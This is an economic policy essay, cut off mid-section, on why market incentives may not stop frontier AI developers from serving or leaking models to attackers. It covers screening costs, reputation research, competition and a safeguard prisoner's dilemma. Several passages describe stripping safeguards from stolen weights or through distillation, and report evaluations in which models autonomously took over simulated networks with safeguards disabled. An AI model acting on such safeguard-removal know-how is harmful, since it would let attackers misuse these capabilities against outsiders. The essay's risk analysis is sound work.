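# Why market incentives may fail to keep frontier AI from a buyer or thief who means harm

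## The claim and what it assumes

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies train these models and sell the public, businesses and governments access to them. A model's developer is the company that trains it and sells or releases it. Developers have commercial reasons to prevent damage, because customers drop suppliers they no longer trust, injured people sue, and legislators write new rules after scandals. Many people who worry about AI misuse accept this but argue that a market can make developers careful on average and still let one malicious person or group obtain a capability that does enormous harm.

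The words "on average" matter a great deal to this claim. Suppose a thousand people with bad intentions try to use a model over some years, and the developer stops 999 of them. That is a fine record by any commercial standard, but whether it is good enough for everyone else depends on how much harm the remaining person can do with the model.

The argument has four premises:

1. One user, or a small group, can do very large harm with the help of a frontier model.
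2. That harm falls mostly on outsiders, people who neither sold the model nor bought its use.
3. The developer bears only part of the harm, through lost business, lawsuits and penalties.
4. One success is enough: a single attacker who gets through can cause a catastrophe, however many others the developer has stopped.

If all four assumptions hold, a developer that weighs only its own gains and losses will guard its model less than the public would want, and the shortfall may include the case people fear most. This can happen even when the developer is competent, law-abiding and profitable, and only the attacker means harm.

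Premises 2 and 3 together describe an externality, a cost that falls on people who are not party to a transaction. Factory smoke is the textbook case. NotPetya, destructive software that Russia used against Ukrainian businesses in 2017, imposed the same kind of cost on firms that had no part in the conflict. It spread around the world and did over $10 billion of damage, as Withers (2025) recounts in *Tipping the Scales*.

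However, one of the two premises can be true without the other. If courts made a developer pay for every loss that its model helped to cause, outsiders would still suffer the harm first, but the developer would bear the cost, and premise 3 would fail. Premise 3 could also fail because a developer might lose more in business and share price after a frightening incident than the victims lost. That is plausible for a modest incident but not for a catastrophe, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth.

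Premise 4 is partly arithmetic. If *n* people try, and each gets past the safeguards with probability *p*, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, if the attempts are independent. If safeguards stop 99% of attempts, ten attempts give about a 10% chance of at least one success, and a hundred give about 63%. These numbers are only illustrative, because real attempts aren't independent. Attackers share tricks that work, and developers learn from the attempts they catch. Someone who gets past a safeguard must also do much more to carry out an attack.

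What "one success" means also depends on the kind of harm. Withers repeats the computer security commonplace that defenders must protect everything while attackers "need only succeed once", where success means finding one way into one network. The damage from such a break-in is usually limited, whereas a contagious pathogen might keep spreading after a single release. Premise 4 is therefore strong for pandemics but much weaker for break-ins, where damage mostly adds up incident by incident and a safeguard that stops most attackers prevents most of the harm.

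### Deterring the buyer and deterring the seller

For most goods, society relies on criminal law to deter buyers from misusing them, so sellers have little to worry about. A shop sells kitchen knives without asking what they are for because nearly all customers either mean no harm or fear prison, and because one knife can do only limited harm.

The threat of punishment does not deter some buyers. A person who expects to die in the attack does not fear a prison sentence, a hacker working for a foreign government does not expect extradition, and many criminals expect not to be caught. Police can still catch some of them before they act, and a plot with many members is more likely to leak. But a capable AI model may reduce the number of accomplices a plot needs, which would make leaks less likely.

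Different things deter the seller: lost business, lawsuits and public rules. Punishing either the attacker or the developer doesn't automatically deter the other. A longer prison term for the attacker, for example, doesn't affect the developer's finances. When the buyer can't be deterred, the seller's care matters much more than it does in the knife trade, so the argument concentrates on what the seller stands to gain and lose.

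### Three routes to a capability

A model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. An attacker can therefore gain access to a model's abilities in three ways, which differ in who controls the weights.

**Buying access.** Most customers have hosted access, which means the model stays on the provider's computers and they reach it through an app or a programming interface. The provider can see what a customer asks for, refuse it, and close the account. Safeguards are measures like these, along with training that makes the model decline harmful requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several layers of safeguards: refusals trained into the model, automated classifiers that look for abuse, and later efforts to detect and disrupt abusers. Because customers pay, the developer earns something,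 if only a little, from serving a dangerous one.

**Stealing the weights.** A thief who copies the weights can run the model on other machines, where the developer can't monitor its use or ban accounts. The only safeguard left is the model's trained reluctance to help with harm, which the thief could try to remove with further training. The developer earns nothing from the theft and is one of its victims, but if the thief uses the model for an attack, the main victims are other people.

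**Downloading a free model.** Some developers publish the weights of a model for anyone to download. Once copies of such an open-weight model exist, nobody can recall them, and the developer may never learn who has one. These models trail the best hosted ones, but AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found in July 2026 that the gap in cyber abilities had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured in 2025. Part of this catching up may come from distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy some of its abilities. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a committee of the US Congress that distillation carries over a model's abilities without its safeguards, so releasing the copy openly gives malicious users those abilities with the safeguards missing. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, which is supported by large developers with a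 commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying their models, but that interest does not undermine the technical point.

Criminal law applies to an attacker who buys access to a model, steals its weights or downloads them from an open release, but the developer's incentives differ greatly across these routes. Turning away a suspicious customer loses a sale, protecting weights from thieves costs money and slows down staff, and an open-weight release leaves no customer to turn away. Even perfect customer screening would achieve little if the same weights leaked soon afterwards.

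### Who would want mass harm?

The argument supposes that somebody will want to use one of these routes for mass harm. The best-known case for expecting this is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but physics might have turned out otherwise. In that case, banning glass would have been unlikely to work.

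Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states have only a limited ability to prevent crimes, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. Some people belong to what he calls the "apocalyptic residual", meaning they would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them. Bostrom lists ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity about what would happen among their possible reasons. A randomly chosen person is very unlikely to have such a motive, but in a large enough population someone almost certainly does.

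The danger depends on how easy an attack is and how much damage it can do. Bostrom compares two cases in which five semi-skilled people must work for a year to make a weapon. If the weapon is one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. If it is a pathogen that can kill billions in a single release, he expects civilisation would probably fall within a few years. He notes that al-Qaeda and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

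The argument about markets uses one part of Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the "apocalyptic residual" of people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves, and does not need most of the rest. Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation at the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. A developer's incentives go wrong at far lower levels of harm, whenever the harm is much larger than the developer's own share of it. The argument does not always require apocalyptic motives either, because it also applies to an extortionist who wants money or a state that wants to cripple a rival's power grid. Bostrom treats the truth of his hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

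The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In a reply also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see anyone produce a data series in which small groups become able to do more damage over time, whether by guns, germs or hacking. He also worries that extreme cases make bad policy. The lack of such a series weakens any claim about a general historical trend, but it matters less for a claim about one particular technology. The people in the residual are harmless as long as they lack the means to do damage, so premise 1 depends on whether a frontier model supplies those means, which researchers can test.

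### How much a model helps with computer attacks

In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) distinguish between whether a system can serve a given malicious purpose at all, how well it does so compared with other means, and whether people use it that way in practice. There is now a fair amount of evidence on each of these questions for cyberattacks.

AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take humans 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and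 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The network had no human defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which someone had already gained access.

In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the first of its models to receive that rating. Under the company's rules, a model earns the rating if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also earns the rating if it can invent and carry out a complete new attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI reports that in tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside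 evaluation, found a meaningful risk to real systems but no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two assessments are in some tension because hardened targets are central to OpenAI's definition, although "hardened" covers a wide range.

A later test's results were closer to OpenAI's view. AISI had spent five months on a tougher simulated network, Zero Energy, with stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that both models took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* puts the counts at 11 of 11 and 12 of 12. Almost anyone could afford such a run, since the newer model's median run cost $168 and lasted 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's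 *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

The result has substantial caveats. A faulty router setting let the models reach internal services that AISI had meant to block at the start. The network had automated protection but no security team, and some standard Windows defences were off for technical reasons. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He added that the simulated network may still be more secure than many real ones.

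AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what someone could do with stolen weights or an equally capable open-weight model. A paying customer using hosted access would have to get past the safeguards first.

Help Net Security notes that AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The help might be modest for a skilled attacker but could provide nearly all of an unskilled attacker's ability, because using a model that needs only a goal takes little expertise. The unskilled attacker would still have to get into a real network and evade its defenders.

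Meserole testified that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced AI agents at several stages of their attacks, and that fairly unsophisticated criminals were selling AI-written ransomware at a profit. Anthropic had already disclosed one espionage campaign, GTG-1002, in 2025. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (December 2026) lists recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that an AI-powered hack put some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions out of action for days. That outage was serious but well short of a catastrophe, and the use of AI in an attack does not prove that the attack would have failed without it.

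Frontier models may do less harm than their test scores suggest. Cyberattacks played a fairly small part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, although many experts had predicted the opposite. Withers attributes this to the months of planning and thousands of hours of labour that a sophisticated attack takes. But a model like Astra would replace that labour, which would weaken the constraint. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) records the complaint that Anthropic had exaggerated the model's capabilities, since GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests. This is a fair criticism of Anthropic's publicity, but it hardly weakens premise 1, because it means that two developers had the capability instead of one.

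Premise 1 looks sound for cyberattacks if "very large harm" means damage on the scale of NotPetya, but it remains unproven if the phrase means mass death.

### How much a model helps with biological weapons

A single success would matter most in biology, but the evidence for premise 1 is much thinner there. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported in December 2025 that AISI had found some systems outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge in biology and chemistry, and brought higher-level laboratory expertise within reach of laypeople. However, knowledge tests don't measure hands-on laboratory work, which is where beginners fail.

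Hong and colleagues measured that part directly in a randomised trial, published in February 2026, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work with or without AI. Of those with AI, 5.2% succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without it. If the two groups were about equal in size, that is roughly four people against five. With so few successes, a moderate effect in either direction remains possible, but the result is evidence against the idea that the models of mid-2025 turned beginners into competent laboratory workers.

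Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that, without safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

The trial and the system card are consistent because they concern different attackers. The trial tested beginners, whereas Anthropic was writing about groups that already have money and skilled people, as Aum Shinrikyo did. Such groups are rarer, but they are the ones for whom a modest improvement might turn a failed programme into a working weapon. No published trial seems to have repeated the laboratory exercise with the models of 2026, so anyone judging premise 1 in biology has to rely largely on developers' assessments of their own products and on an experiment with models well over a year old.

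## What a seller gains and loses by serving a dangerous customer

A developer that sells hosted access to a capable model will probably have a few customers who want to do harm with it. It would rather not serve them, but it first has to identify them, and the price it charges does little to help.

### Why price is a poor filter

A price excludes people who value a service at less than it costs, whatever they want it for. A gang hoping for a ransom of several million dollars will pay more for a month's use of a frontier model than a student or a small charity would, and a foreign intelligence service could easily afford a higher price. Raising the price therefore drives away harmless customers first.

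Developers usually charge by the token, a piece of text that is on average a little shorter than a word. They charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens the customer sends. A very large job of one billion output tokens, or roughly 750 million words, cost $20,000 at the rate OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Sol in September 2026, $20 per million tokens. By November the same amount of output cost from $500 to $40,000, depending on the model. The table uses list prices from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) and Libnanews' *Costs of AI* (2026), and excludes input charges.

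| Model | Developer | Price per million output tokens | Cost of one billion output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | $0.50 | $500 |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | $4.50 | $4,500 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | $10 | $10,000 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | $15 | $15,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $20 | $20,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $40 | $40,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | $40 | $40,000 |

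Prices have been falling quickly, especially for weaker models. OpenAI launched the small model GPT-5.6 Luna in June at $6 per million output tokens and cut the price to $1.20 at the end of July (Woolf 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). Its successor launched in September at $0.50 (Franzen 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). The price of OpenAI's best model fell more slowly, from $50 in September to $40 in November.

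A dangerous job may need far less than a billion tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against AISI's Zero Energy network cost $168. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues pointed out in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that running a trained model is vastly cheaper than creating one, so many more people can afford to misuse a frontier model than to build one.

Developers don't seem to rely on price to keep dangerous customers out. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic charges the same for both, but TecAdmin reports that Anthropic restricts Mythos mainly to organisations that pass a verification programme. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also shared a price, and that Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to approved cyber defenders.

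### The decision to serve or refuse

Consider a seller that is looking at a doubtful account and cares only about money. If it refuses the customer, it gains nothing and risks nothing. If it serves the customer, it earns a margin *m*, which is the revenue from the account minus the cost of serving it. Let *q* be the chance that the customer is malicious, *H* the harm that a malicious customer would do on average with the model's help, and *s* the share of that harm that the seller would bear through lost business, lawsuits and penalties. The seller serves the account if

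*m* > *q* × *s* × *H*

The public would want the seller to leave out *s* and count all the harm, because somebody bears it. It would also want the seller to count the benefit that honest customers get beyond what they pay.

In a hypothetical case, a job earns the seller a margin of $20,000, the chance that the customer is malicious is 1 in 1,000, and the harm would be $1 billion. The expected harm is $1 million, or fifty times the margin, but the seller refuses only if it bears more than 2% of the harm. A seller that bears 1% expects to lose $10,000 and earn $20,000, so it serves the customer, and the expected loss to outsiders is $990,000.

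The example counts the whole $20,000 as margin, ignoring the cost of computing. If that cost took half the revenue, the threshold would fall to 1%. A 1 in 1,000 chance of malice on this scale is far too high for an ordinary customer, so the example describes an account that has already given some cause for suspicion. The average harm would be $1 billion if one malicious customer in ten did as much damage as NotPetya and the other nine failed.

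The 2% threshold may also be less worrying than it sounds. Two percent of $1 billion is $20 million, which is 0.004% of the value of a company worth $500 billion. If people traced a billion-dollar attack to such a company's model, the company would very likely lose more than $20 million. Market incentives alone would therefore probably lead a purely selfish developer to refuse this customer.

The calculation changes when the harm is rarer and larger. Dividing both sides of the formula by *q* shows that the seller refuses only if its own loss from the disaster, *s* × *H*, would exceed *m* / *q*. The next table uses hypothetical numbers, keeping the margin at $20,000 and the expected harm at $1 million while varying *q* and *H*.

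| Chance of malice | Harm | Expected harm | Loss to the seller above which it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | $1 million | $20 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 billion | $1 million | $2 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | $10 trillion | $1 million | $200 billion |

All three accounts carry the same expected harm. A serious scandal could easily cost a large developer $20 million, but few companies have $200 billion to lose. So the incentive to refuse is weakest for a very unlikely attack that would do as much damage as a pandemic, which is the case people fear most.

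No developer can estimate *q* with any confidence at these levels, and I doubt that—

outside a few safety teams—any of them tries. A seller with sales targets to meet can easily treat a tiny chance as zero.

### Known attackers and hidden ones

The best case for trusting the market starts from how little a seller earns from one bad customer. If the seller knows that a customer is malicious, *q* is 1. With the same margin of $20,000 and harm of $1 billion, it refuses if it expects to bear more than 0.002% of the harm. Even a small risk of bad publicity would be enough to make it refuse.

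Developers also turn away customers who aren't known to mean harm. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers. In testing, the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, so presumably many others would pay for it.

Greed for a single sale is therefore a poor explanation of why a developer might serve an attacker. The harder problem is recognizing attackers, who don't identify themselves and many of whose requests look honest. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of copywriting, which can help a company with internal communications or help a propagandist spread disinformation. They add that nearly all attempts to stop bad uses of AI also hinder good ones.

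Finding the attacker costs money. For the hypothetical $20,000 job, suppose that a thorough check of the account costs $15,000 and never makes a mistake, although real screening does. The check costs less than the margin, so checking everyone and serving the honest customers is better than refusing everyone. Checking also removes $1 million of expected harm per account. But a seller that bears 1% of the harm saves only about $10,000 by checking, which is less than the check costs, so it skips the check and serves everyone.

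The same seller would have paid for the check if it had cost $100. Commercial motives are enough to support cheap safeguards, but not enough when a safeguard is expensive and mostly protects strangers. The problem is worse for small jobs. A $168 job might pay for an hour or two of an investigator's time, which leaves no money to run the model.

Precautions against misuse also burden honest customers with delays, intrusive questions and wrongly refused requests. Developers take this seriously because annoyed customers leave. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 triggers about 55% fewer safeguard blocks on legitimate requests than Fable 5.1. Everyone gains if Anthropic achieved this by recognising dangerous requests more accurately, but if it did so partly by loosening the safeguards, some dangerous requests will get through too. The figure alone doesn't show which happened.

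Developers get lopsided feedback about a model's mistakes. A customer whose request is wrongly refused will complain the same day, while the victims of a wrongly approved request may appear months later, and most of them will never have been customers.

### Reputation

The share *s* depends on how other people react to a disaster, and a developer may fear damage to its reputation more than any fine. Economists have measured reputational losses in other industries by taking the fall in a company's market value when the public learns of its misconduct and subtracting the legal penalties. The remainder is roughly the business that investors expect the company to lose.

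Armour, Mayer and Polo (2011), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, measured the reputational losses of companies that British financial regulators had penalised. Britain suited the study because each enforcement case involved only one public announcement, with full details of the penalty, according to the 2017 journal version. On average, the reputational loss was almost nine times the fine. But it occurred only when the misconduct hurt people who dealt with the company, such as customers and investors. When a company had harmed third parties, its share price, if anything, rose slightly when the fine was announced.

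Studies of pollution have found a similar result. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental laws lost market value, but only about as much as they paid in legal penalties. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis with newer data and again found no significant reputational penalty on average.

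A likely explanation is that customers care about misconduct when it suggests how the company might treat them. Clients have a reason to leave a bank that cheats other clients, but a factory's customers still get the same product if it poisons a river. In a column for VoxEU, Armour, Mayer and Polo concluded that regulators should impose much larger penalties for harm to third parties, because the risk to a company's reputation won't deter it.

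This is bad news for anyone who hopes that reputation will prevent AI misuse, because most victims of an attack would be outsiders. Still, the comparison with AI is loose. These studies cover ordinary financial and environmental offences, and a pandemic or a long power cut would attract far more attention. A large computer attack would also probably hit many of the developer's own business customers, who would then have the same reason to leave as the clients of a dishonest bank. I'd—

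with some hesitation—expect a cyberattack on that scale to cost a developer more in reputation than pollution costs a factory.

Concern for reputation also restrains a developer only if people learn which model the attacker used. Often only the developer knows, because it holds the records of the customer's requests. After Anthropic disclosed the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, Takshashila's *AI Safety is a Market Failure* argued that a company that reveals misuse risks a lower valuation, a damaged reputation and closer attention from regulators, while competitors that keep quiet go unpunished. The post gives no figures, and Anthropic did choose to publish. But when outsiders can't trace an attack themselves, a developer can bear less of the harm by staying silent.

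### What customers will pay for

Customers could make developers more careful by choosing safer suppliers. Emily Kilcrease and Geoffrey Gertz consider how far customers will do this in *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They compare four markets, drawing on published material and dozens of confidential interviews, but don't claim to show that one kind of market causes better outcomes than another.

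Established companies tend to be cautious buyers because they have to satisfy regulators and their security departments monitor how staff use AI. A company that runs critical infrastructure could face lawsuits and disgrace if an AI system disrupted a vital service. Industry insiders expect businesses to become the largest source of AI revenue, so CNAS thinks developers may compete to show that their models are reliable.

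Even a cautious business may struggle to tell which model is safe. Developers publish model cards, which describe a new model and its test results, but each company uses its own format and writes mainly for technical readers. Some large insurers have also begun to exclude AI from their general liability policies because they can't quantify the risk.

Governments will probably be the most cautious buyers and the most likely to treat a catastrophe as their own loss. They can also write safety requirements into their contracts, which other buyers may then adopt. But a government can also press a developer to loosen its safeguards for military or police work. CNAS cites the contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as an example.

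CNAS expects much weaker demand for safety from consumers. They may worry about a breach that exposes their own data, but they worry less about whether the product they use makes cyberattacks on others more likely.

A developer may keep a model for itself, for example to do research or trade shares. Fewer people can then misuse it. But no customers will ask for safeguards, and the company may spend less on protection because it assumes the model will stay inside the company, even though it could still leak.

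CNAS expects business customers' caution to have "imperfect but nonetheless positive" side effects for national security. That is plausible for reliability, since a model that follows instructions for a bank will probably follow them for others, but it is less convincing for misuse. The bank wants a model that works and keeps its data confidential, and it gains almost nothing when the developer turns away someone who wants to attack a hospital. The bank's security team may even prefer a supplier with looser restrictions.

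Market incentives may fail to stop a seller from serving a dangerous customer partly because people care more about themselves than about strangers. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist who has written a free-market textbook, illustrates this with an example adapted from Smith. Someone watching news of an earthquake that killed 100,000 people accidentally cuts off a fingertip. When they call their mother in distress and she asks what is wrong, they will tell her about the finger rather than the earthquake.

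But even customers who do care about strangers have little reason to pay extra to protect them. The same essay describes a bakery that pollutes the air. Everyone might prefer cleaner bakeries, yet one customer's purchases barely affect the air, so each customer buys the cheaper bread.

The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose a million customers could each pay an extra $50 a year for safeguards that would prevent $1 billion of expected damage. Together they would spend $50 million and prevent twenty times as much harm. But one customer's $50 prevents about $1,000 of damage spread over everyone in the world, so that customer's own share of the benefit is far less than a cent. By contrast, a customer who pays for better protection of their own data gets most of the benefit.

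### Staff, investors and legislators

Employees can put pressure on a developer even when its customers don't. A researcher who would be ashamed to have helped a mass murderer can leave for a rival, and good researchers are hard to replace. This pressure probably works best on large, visible decisions, such as whether to release a model, because few researchers will hear about a single suspicious account.

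Investors want to avoid a scandal, but they also want growth. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which have a stated mission beyond profit, so their managers have some room to turn money down. In spring 2026 both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and according to CNAS their investor documents projected profits only from 2028 for Anthropic and 2030 for OpenAI. Takshashila asks whether Anthropic's incentives would stay the same once it was listed. The British evidence on fines gives some reason to doubt that they would, since shareholders punished companies for harming customers and investors but not for harming outsiders.

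Developers may also fear that a disaster will bring strict new laws, which could cost them far more than a fine. However, the laws would bind careful developers too, so the careless developer would bear only part of the cost. Public anger also does not always lead to legislation. CNAS notes that Americans have thought badly of social media companies for several years without any substantial change in regulation.

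*Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, concluded that self-regulation was unlikely to give enough protection and that governments would have to intervene. Not all of the contributors necessarily endorsed every claim. Anderljung and colleagues saw voluntary standards as a useful first step, and they warned that hasty or badly aimed rules could hold back innovation, including safety research.

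The paper's reasons were mostly technical: dangerous abilities can appear without warning, safeguards can fail, and models spread quickly. The paper did not try to measure how much of the harm a developer would bear, so it is better evidence of what informed people feared in 2023 than of how strong the commercial incentives are.

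## Competition among suppliers and the release of free models

When a developer turns away a suspicious customer, that customer may go to a competitor. A malicious buyer can succeed even if most suppliers are careful, as long as one has a good enough model and weak enough checks.

### How the odds change with more suppliers

The formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, also applies when *n* is the number of independent suppliers a buyer tries. Suppose each supplier stops 95% of malicious buyers, so *p* is 5%. A malicious buyer who tries ten suppliers has a 40% chance of getting access from at least one, and one who tries thirty has a 79% chance.

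Suppliers differ in how carefully they screen buyers, and the least careful one matters most. Suppose nine suppliers would each sell to a harmful buyer 1% of the time, and a tenth would do so half the time. A buyer who tries all ten then succeeds 54% of the time. If the nine careful suppliers all halve their error rates, that figure falls only to 52%. If the careless supplier halves its error rate instead, the figure falls to 31%, so money spent on screening would do the most good at the company least inclined to spend it.

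The formula exaggerates the danger when suppliers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose one malicious buyer in twenty has a cover story that fools every supplier, and the other nineteen fool nobody. Each supplier then lets through 5% of malicious buyers, and so does the whole market, however many suppliers it has. Developers that copy each other's checks bring the market closer to this case. Shared warnings also reduce the danger, because a buyer banned by one company is then less likely to get past the next. But a buyer who learns from each refusal becomes more likely to succeed with each attempt.

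The formula also assumes that every supplier's model is capable of the harmful task. A lax supplier with a weak model adds no danger, so *n* should count only suppliers whose models are good enough. For the hardest tasks that number starts at one or two, but it can grow quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to take over The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated company network. By the summer four publicly released closed models had done it, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British institute and its American counterpart. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had also done it, in one of ten attempts.

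UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. They tested the American models with safeguards switched off to reduce refusals. But Kimi K3 was a much weaker attacker. On average it reached step 17 of 32 in The Last Ones, against 28.5 for the best American models. An attacker could therefore choose between a lax supplier and a top model but couldn't easily have both, which the simple formula doesn't account for.

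More suppliers also weaken the public-spirited reason for refusing a buyer. With ten suppliers and a *p* of 5%, a refusal by one of them stops the buyer only if the other nine also refuse, which happens 63% of the time. With thirty suppliers, the other twenty-nine all refuse 23% of the time. A sales manager can then argue, with some truth, that the customer would have found a model anyway. The selfish reason for refusing weakens less, because the press and the courts will look at the company whose model the attacker used, whatever its competitors might have done.

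### Safeguards as a prisoner's dilemma

Competition may also reduce what each supplier spends on safeguards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raised this worry in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate filters that detect and block output related to biological weapons. Amodei credits some other companies with doing the same, but notes that not every company does and that nothing requires any of them to continue. He is concerned that a prisoner's dilemma may develop, in which each company gains by defecting whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if nobody defected.

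A made-up example shows what has to be true for this to happen. Developers A and B each earn $50 million a year with filters in place. A developer that drops its filters saves $5 million in running costs. It also takes customers worth $10 million in profit from its rival, because it refuses fewer legitimate requests. But each developer that drops its filters makes a scandal more likely, and because a scandal hurts the whole industry, this costs A and B an average of $6 million a year each.

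| Yearly profit, $ million | B keeps its filters | B drops its filters |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its filters** | A 50, B 50 | A 34, B 59 |
| **A drops its filters** | A 59, B 34 | A 43, B 43 |

A earns $9 million more by dropping its filters, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both drop them and earn $43 million each, although they would have earned $50 million each if both had kept them. The table leaves out the people an attack would hurt.

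The result depends heavily on the $6 million figure. If a scandal cost each company only $1 million for every company without filters, both would earn $53 million without filters, which is more than they earn with them. The developers would then face no dilemma, because both would gain by dropping their filters and only outsiders would lose. Amodei describes the problem both as a prisoner's dilemma and as a negative externality, but the two call for different remedies. Developers in a prisoner's dilemma want a binding agreement to keep their filters and might write one themselves. If the harm falls only on outsiders, developers have no reason to want such an agreement, so someone else has to impose it.

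A company loses the incentive to drop its filters if it would bear enough of the resulting damage itself. In the example, an extra expected loss of more than $9 million a year would be enough, such as a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 billion. Attackers would add to the expected loss by moving to whichever company had dropped its filters. If ten developers each have ten malicious customers and nine of the developers start screening well, the tenth may end up with most of the hundred, which puts it at greater risk than if the others had stayed lenient.

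Developers also face this choice year after year. A company that drops its filters can expect its rivals to follow, so its gain would be temporary. That expectation often sustains cooperation among a few firms that can see what the others are doing. Rivals can test each other's models for obvious refusals, but they can't easily see how many accounts another company investigates.

The temptation to drop the filters can be partly measured. Amodei writes that the classifiers account for "close to 5% of total inference costs" in some models, where inference means running the model for customers. This is Anthropic's own figure, it covers only filters for biological weapons, and it leaves out the sales a company loses when filters block honest users. If computing took half of the $20,000 from the earlier hypothetical job, the filters would cost about $500. A saving that small is unlikely to decide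 which model a customer chooses when list prices range from $10 to $40 per million output tokens. But a company that spent $10 billion a year on running its models would notice the saving, which could be up to $500 million.

Amodei has a commercial interest here, because a law requiring rivals to run the same filters would remove a disadvantage for Anthropic. But Anthropic was paying for the filters voluntarily when he wrote. That counts against the simplest version of the dilemma, in which every company defects at once.

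### A race between developers

Developers also compete to build the next model first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race as *n* teams competing to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and ends in disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

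A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

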